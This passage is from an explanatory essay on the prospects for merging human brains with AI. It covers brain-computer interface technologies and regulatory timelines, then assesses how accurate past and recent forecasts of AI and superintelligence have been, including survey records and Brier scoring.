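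All of these measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies and senses, so a faster stream of thought could in principle exist in the brain. Nobody knows what sets the limit. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that the usual explanation is competition for some limited resource in the brain, but that nobody specifies the resource. An implant might one day get around the limit, but the evidence so far gives no reason to expect it. The argument therefore seriously weakens Musk's version of the merger, in which a person's existing thoughts simply come out faster. It is a weaker objection to a version in which the machine takes part in thinking before anything becomes conscious, though that version is also the furthest from any experiment.

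### Ultrasound, nanoparticles and nanobots

Several groups hope to avoid wires. Merge Labs, the company Altman co-founded, came out of secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million. It wants to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without putting an implant into brain tissue. According to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), the company is thinking "in decades rather than years", a much more cautious timeline than those proposed for superintelligence.

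Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, while electrodes like Neuralink's record only from nearby cells. Merge co-founder Sumner Norman says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that ultrasound can also resolve details of about 100 micrometres. That resolution is impressive for a whole brain, but a cube 100 micrometres wide holds about 70 neurons. Merge therefore wants to add proteins that attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. The proteins would have to reach the right cells, keep working and not provoke the immune system. The company has been recruiting immunologists.

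Reports differ on whether Merge has started testing on people. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a Ukrainian news article, mentions tests on patients with brain injuries. BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an anonymous database entry, lists the project as preclinical, with no published human data. Both could be right if the tests involve only the ultrasound equipment, since imaging a patient's brain is a much smaller step than adding new proteins to it.

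Another company, Aleph, used ultrasound to take a detailed three-dimensional picture of the blood vessels in a living person's brain through the intact skull (*Ultrasound imaging of the brain*, 2026). Earlier work of this kind usually required removing a piece of the skull. Active neurons draw more blood, so Aleph hopes to infer thoughts from changes in blood flow. But blood flow takes seconds to respond, and a sentence may be finished by then. Aleph also has yet to show that it can read anything from the vessels through the skull.

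Subsense, the start-up that Kurzweil advises, plans to control its inhaled nanoparticles with magnetic coils in a cap. The charged particles would stimulate neurons or read their activity, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. The cap shown at the company's September event was a non-working mock-up, and the experiments so far have been on mice. Chowdhry (2026), in *Subsense*, reports that the company wants to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease first and sell a consumer device later. Its chief executive, Tetiana Aleksandrova, says only that such interfaces may "eventually" become one of the most intimate technologies people have made.

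Kurzweil's forecast for the 2030s requires nanobots, which are harder to develop than particles. A nanobot would have to travel through the capillaries, find a suitable place, detect or trigger a neuron's firing, and exchange data with a computer outside the body, using very little power. Nobody has demonstrated such a robot in an animal. The closest is perhaps NeuroSwarm3, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, a gold-coated particle 63 nanometres across that converts a neuron's electrical signal into a change in infrared light. Superinteressante's *Chip injetável pode penetrar no cérebro* reports that NeuroSwarm3's developers had tested it only on cells in the laboratory. They still had to find ways to steer the particles and inject enough of them without causing deadly inflammation.

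Getting the light out of the brain is another problem. Marblestone and colleagues give scattering lengths in brain tissue of 25 to 200 micrometres for visible and near-infrared light, so light from deep in the brain changes direction many times before it reaches the skull. A detector outside might register that many particles had responded, but it could hardly be used to identify which neurons were responsible. Particles this small solve the problem of space, but a link would still need a way to communicate with them.

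### From the first patient to a healthy customer

In the United States, a company normally runs a small safety trial before the pivotal trial, and the FDA then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Neuralink needed almost three years from its first patient to get permission for its pivotal trial. Earlier implants took seven to eleven years from the first person to approval:

| Implant | First person | US approval | Years |
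|---|---|---|---|
| Multichannel cochlear implant, for deafness | 1978 | 1985 | 7 |
| Deep brain stimulation, for tremor | 1987 | 1997 | 10 |
| NeuroPace stimulator, for epilepsy | 2004 | 2013 | 9 |
| Argus implant, for blindness | 2002 | 2013 | 11 |

If Neuralink takes as long as these four devices did, counting from January 2024, its implant would be approved between 2031 and 2035, and only for patients with particular conditions. UNIAN reports that the company wants to start implanting healthy people by 2030. To do that with full approval, Neuralink would have to move faster than any of the four devices did and meet a stricter standard.

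Implants for healthy people would have to be safer than implants for patients, because healthy people have less to gain. For someone who can't speak or move, a 1% risk of infection may be well worth taking. If a million healthy people took the same risk so they could type less, 10,000 of them would get an infection. Regulators would want proof that complications were much rarer, and ruling out rare complications takes large trials. To be 95% confident that a complication affects fewer than one person in 1,000, a company has to follow about 3,000 people without seeing any cases. That is nearly thirty times the number of people who have ever had a long-term brain-computer interface.

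Regulators sometimes approve elective surgery on an organ that works. Laser eye surgery won US approval about seven years after the first operations on sighted eyes. But its benefit was obvious to anyone who wore glasses, and it didn't require opening the skull or maintaining a device afterwards. Deep brain stimulation is a closer comparison to an elective brain implant, and after almost forty years it is still a treatment for illness.

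Healthy people might get implants sooner by other routes. American doctors are allowed to use an approved device for purposes the FDA hasn't approved, and a country with looser rules could attract customers from abroad. Either route could lead to a first healthy user well before a mass market exists. Buyers would also depend on the manufacturer staying in business. Zheng and Meister note that the main makers of retinal implants are gone, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

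In 2025, seven Chinese government departments called for breakthroughs in key brain-computer interface technologies by 2027 and for two or three globally influential companies by 2030. China could meet both targets with medical devices and headsets, so they are little evidence of when healthy people will have implants and no evidence about a merger.

### If superintelligence came first

A superintelligence might make most of these extrapolations irrelevant. It could design electrodes, proteins and low-power chips that nobody has thought of, and find patterns in brain recordings that today's decoders miss. In *Investing in Merge Labs*, OpenAI already expects AI to speed up Merge Labs' research, including its bioengineering. If a shortage of ideas is holding the field back, a merger could follow superintelligence much sooner than the trend in channel counts suggests.

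Other steps take time because problems can take years to appear in a living brain. The Utrecht patient's implant became unreliable only after almost seven years, and a faster analysis of her first year might not have revealed the problem. The following schedule is invented, but it gives an idea of how much this matters:

| Stage | Without superintelligence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Design the device and learn to decode thoughts | 15 years | 1 year |
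| Test it in animals | 3 years | 2 years |
| Test it in patients | 8 years | 6 years |
| Test it in healthy volunteers | 5 years | 4 years |
| Total | 31 years | 13 years |

Here superintelligence makes the design work 15 times as fast, but the whole project only 2.4 times as fast. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027, the merger would come at the end of 2040. If the design work took no time at all, the merger would come only one year earlier.

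The trials might become even shorter. Companies could run them in parallel, and a superintelligence might simulate a brain well enough to predict what an implant would do over ten years. Somebody would still have to check the first predictions against real brains, unless people were willing to trust them unchecked. An implant that doctors could easily remove and replace would need less evidence of durability. People who feared being left behind might also accept risks that no regulator would approve today. These possibilities make a merger in the 2030s conceivable. A merger within a year or two of superintelligence would mean giving people a device that nobody had observed for more than a year or two.

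Better AI also makes a brain-computer link less necessary for many purposes. Zheng and Meister point out that a paralysed person could control a robot with two or three spoken words if the robot guessed the rest correctly. A healthy person could give similarly brief instructions to a very capable AI assistant by phone, so an implant would have to offer more than convenience to be worth an operation.

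The limit on the speed of conscious thought could remain after all the engineering problems are solved. A superintelligence could build a link that carried a megabit per second, but the person using it might still make choices at 10 or 50 bits per second. To raise that rate, the superintelligence would have to discover what sets the limit and then alter the brain, and doctors would have to test both the link and the alteration in people.

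## How earlier dated predictions have turned out

In the 1960s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) gives the usual date for the sentence, 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and the prediction was wrong either way. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the error, because Simon also expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving people face to face. That helps explain what Simon expected to happen to employment, but it doesn't make his claim about machines' abilities any more accurate, because people can have a comparative advantage even at work that machines do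 better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than elsewhere.

Simon had also said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Between 1962 and 1970, I. J. Good's predicted date moved sixteen years later. He first guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and then expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

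Some of the famous failed predictions may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found clear errors elsewhere in the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Not all computer scientists were optimistic, either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected AI at adult human level within 20 years, but 42% expected it to take more than 50 years, putting it after 2022.

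### Always about twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint of any range. About a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The pattern was much the same among the 15 predictions that had already failed.

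Their best-known finding was that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical answers. It came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, so Kurzweil and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. They agreed with the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by profession:

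| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although the data are limited. People who had chosen to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, a selection effect that is also a problem for the surveys.

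The tendency to predict dates about twenty years away remains after the correction. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, predictions made before and after 2000 were similarly far ahead. If forecasters had been converging on a real date, later predictions should have placed it fewer years away. However, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a collection he examined came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012. The pattern may reflect the habits of these few groups more than a general tendency among forecasters.

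The current forecasts of one or two years don't fit this pattern. A person who predicts something twenty years away will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction, but Musk and Amodei will still be running their companies on the dates they have named.

### In time to save the forecaster

A more cynical theory is that people predict that a technology will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, called this the Maes-Garreau law. It is partly named after Pattie Maes of MIT, who reportedly listed people who predicted that they would upload their minds to computers, and found that the predicted dates matched their seventieth birthdays. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

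Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the pattern held, older forecasters should have predicted much shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait in the cleaned dataset was −0.017, which is practically zero.

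As AI Impacts notes, though, human-level AI would not by itself save anyone's life. Wishful thinking might influence predicted dates for uploading or the Singularity more, and so perhaps dates for a merger, but nobody has tested this properly. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, but a single case can't settle whether wishful thinking affects the dates.

### Kurzweil marks his own work

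In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and more for 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of the predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and gave himself a success rate of 86%.

Other graders have given Kurzweil much lower scores. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the book as one of five case studies, and Armstrong recruited volunteers from an internet forum to grade its predictions. They rated roughly half of the predictions for 2009 as true or mostly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, volunteers rated more than half as simply false. The programmer Dan Luu graded a different selection of Kurzweil's predictions in 2022 and found 7% accurate.

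Much of the gap between Kurzweil's scores for his predictions and other people's comes from how strictly they read them. Kurzweil tends to count a prediction as correct if the technology existed somewhere by the date, while others want it to be as common as he said it would be. But even on a lenient reading, he was wrong that people would dictate most text by 2009 and that keyboards would be rare by 2019. The lower scores for 2019 also suggest that his forecasts become less accurate the further ahead he looks, which is a reason for caution about his 2045 prediction.

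Kurzweil's most famous short-term prediction has done better. He has long said that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text. In a 2025 experiment, judges who chatted for five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a person took the AI for the human 73% of the time. Few people in 1999 would have expected that before 2029. Kurzweil's bet on a much harder version of the test, with two-hour interviews, is still open.

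### Musk's dates for Neuralink

| When Musk said it | What was to happen | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | A product for severe brain injuries | About 2021 | None on the market yet |
| April 2017 | An implant that people without disabilities can use | 2025–2027 | Not so far |
| July 2019 | First human patient | End of 2020 | January 2024 |
| May 2020 | People no longer need to talk | 2025–2030 | Not so far |
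| February 2021 | First human trials | End of 2021 | January 2024 |
| December 2021 | First human patient | End of 2022 | January 2024 |
| November 2022 | First human patient | About May 2023 | January 2024 |
| January 2025 | 20 to 30 new patients | End of 2025 | 16 |

Musk usually hedged these dates with phrases like "if things go well", and some of the delay was outside his control because Neuralink needed the FDA's permission. Even so, his errors were consistent. He made four forecasts of a first patient or trial, each 6 to 17 months ahead, and the actual waits were two to three times as long. His forecasting became more accurate once Neuralink began operating on people regularly, and the company missed its 2025 target by only four patients.

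The correction that fits Musk's 2019 Neuralink forecast, multiplying the time he allowed by two or three, doesn't carry over to his 2024 forecast of a megabit per second within five years. In 2019 Neuralink had a device, a robot to implant it and a known list of things left to do, whereas nobody knows how a person would use a megabit per second. The same correction would move that forecast to between 2034 and 2039. Musk's April 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 also failed, since AI at that date still couldn't do many things that ordinary professionals could.

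### What Amodei said about code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which meant by 10 September 2025 at the latest. He also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of the code.

Amodei didn't specify whose code his forecast covered. If he meant all code, which is the natural reading, the forecast failed by a wide margin, since even at Google, AI generated only half of new code in 2026. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was already right for Anthropic, or at least for many of its teams. One participant in the discussion of *2025 in ai predictions*, a forum post that collects such forecasts, thought he was probably wrong but would not have been surprised if the true share was quite high. Anthropic reported in its securities filing of October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90%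 of the company's code in September, which is firm evidence for the figure at Anthropic a year after the deadline.

The prediction about "essentially all" code can't be proved wrong, because it includes the word "may". Both halves of the forecast could also easily come true without the change people expect. Anthropic still employs engineers, who now direct and check the work. A reader in 2025 who took 90% of the code to mean 90% of the job would have been misled even if the number had been exactly right.

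### Milestones that arrived early

Nearly all the errors so far have come from expecting progress too soon. Since about 2022, though, many careful forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has.

AI Impacts' surveys asked when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. The blogger Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did very well. They put six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. Those surveyed in 2022 did very badly. They were too late on all nine milestones that AI had reached by the time he graded them, and eight fell outside their range. Some of the nine had happened before the survey began, such as a program beating champion poker players in 2019, which the 2022 group expected in 2027. ChatGPT, released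 about three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that respondents had thought were four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a problem of that difficulty and gave the same number whenever anyone asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's date moved back by three years. His theory would explain predictions that are too early as well as ones that are too late. A researcher who always answers "twenty years" would have wrongly predicted AI by 1985 when asked in 1965, and would give too late a date if asked shortly before AI arrives.

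The largest error was in predictions about mathematics. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037, but AI did it in 2026. Predictions about physical tasks have been too early. The 2016 group expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, and AI still doesn't seem able to do this.

The Forecasting Research Institute found similar errors in its 2022 forecasting tournament. Participants had predicted AI's scores on three benchmarks and when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, AI experts had given a 24.6% chance of results at least as good as those that occurred, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. A well-calibrated group would average around 50%, because results would beat its median forecast about as often as they fell short.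 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, while the median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel may have repeated the mistake this year. The institute reports that in April and May the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, while the superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which beat the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. If the 80% horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months since, as METR's main measure has, it passed eight hours in October, a level the median expert expected in 2030.

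### Who changed their dates in November 2026

The AI Futures group had moved its dates back the previous December, The Independent reported, but it and others brought their dates forward after METR's report on Anthropic. Christiano's change has probably attracted the most attention, because he helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and had a reputation for caution. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). On the same podcast in 2023, he had given a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would reach a harder milestone, being able to build a shell around a star to capture its energy.

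Christiano gives two main reasons. One is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. The other, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), is that AI had produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month, which he thought would have been a very productive decade for human mathematicians. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) infer in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated maths. Zvi (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have outlined nearly the same future in 2016, apart from the timing.

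Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60% in an earlier interview with the Limitless Podcast. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he had argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job was holding it back. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was already thinking in months rather than years, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that Christiano's interview moved him further in that direction. His forecast and Christiano's are therefore not independent, and most of the other forecasters were also reacting to METR's report.

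Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept to much later dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data could keep accelerating their own progress over many orders of magnitude, and he thinks the present evidence is too weak to show that they could. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later grew less comfortable with that position and complained that "people are updating too quickly".

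Zvi, by contrast, thinks that much of November's revision came from people accepting evidence they should have accepted months earlier, and that they should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying without needing METR's visit. The change in Lifland's forecast gives this view some support. His median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of one report, which suggests that either the report was extraordinary or the earlier median had very little evidence behind it. Zvi still thinks some people have gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

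### How to score a forecaster

The usual score for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. These are the scores for a single question, whether AI would reach gold standard at the Olympiad by the end of 2025:

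| Forecaster | Probability given in 2022 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher | At least 16% | 0.71 or better |
| Someone with no idea | 50% | 0.25 |

The ignorant forecaster gets a much better score here, so a single question can't show who forecasts well. Events that are correctly given an 8% chance still happen 8% of the time. Over many questions, the luck evens out. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on each of ten questions and eight of the events happen. The score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10, or 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

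Forecasters have shown this kind of skill on questions about AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 Metaculus questions which found that the site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule, though the advantage was only about 70% as large on the 56 questions about AI. Forecasters with good records are worth consulting on whether a benchmark score will pass some level next year.

Forecasters' scores are less useful for judging their predictions about superintelligence. Two hypothetical forecasters might both have a score of 0.16 over fifty short-range questions, while one gives superintelligence a 33% chance of arriving within a year and the other gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, their scores after 51 questions will be 0.159 and 0.157, which are too close to tell them apart. The year's outcome would also be weak evidence about which of them was right about superintelligence. Someone who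 had thought the two equally likely to be right should afterwards favour the sceptic by only 59% to 41%, because the other forecaster had also given a 67% chance that it wouldn't arrive.

It's also doubtful that skill at forecasting benchmark scores transfers to forecasting superintelligence. Armstrong and Sotala argue from research on expertise that people judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast benchmark scores a year ahead get that practice and feedback, but the arrival of the first superintelligence can't provide either. Armstrong and Sotala also argue that people can forecast progress fairly well when it comes from steady work but not when it requires a new insight, and they give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody could sensibly date. The 2022 tournament adds to the doubt, since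 the institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy over the first few years and how likely they thought a catastrophe was in the long run.

### Why a string of failures was inevitable

All the predicted dates for the first superintelligence that have already passed were wrong. That would be true even on the day before superintelligence arrived, so it can't show that the next date is wrong. But confident, clever people with inside knowledge have been wrong by decades, which is a good reason to spread a forecast over more years. Zvi goes too far when he writes that past predictive failures are "not what is important", at least when the same person uses the same method again.

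A prediction made with a different method may still repeat an old mistake. Muehlhauser traces some of the early optimism to the belief that chess was the essence of intelligence, so a machine that mastered it would soon master everything else. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. Christiano makes a similar argument about mathematics. His is better supported, because general-purpose models produced many of the new proofs, and the same models already write code and run experiments. It also requires a smaller first step, from mathematics to AI research rather than to all human work. But it still starts from a subject in which a computer can check the answer, and METR's tests in November found AI weakest on tasks whose results can't be checked.
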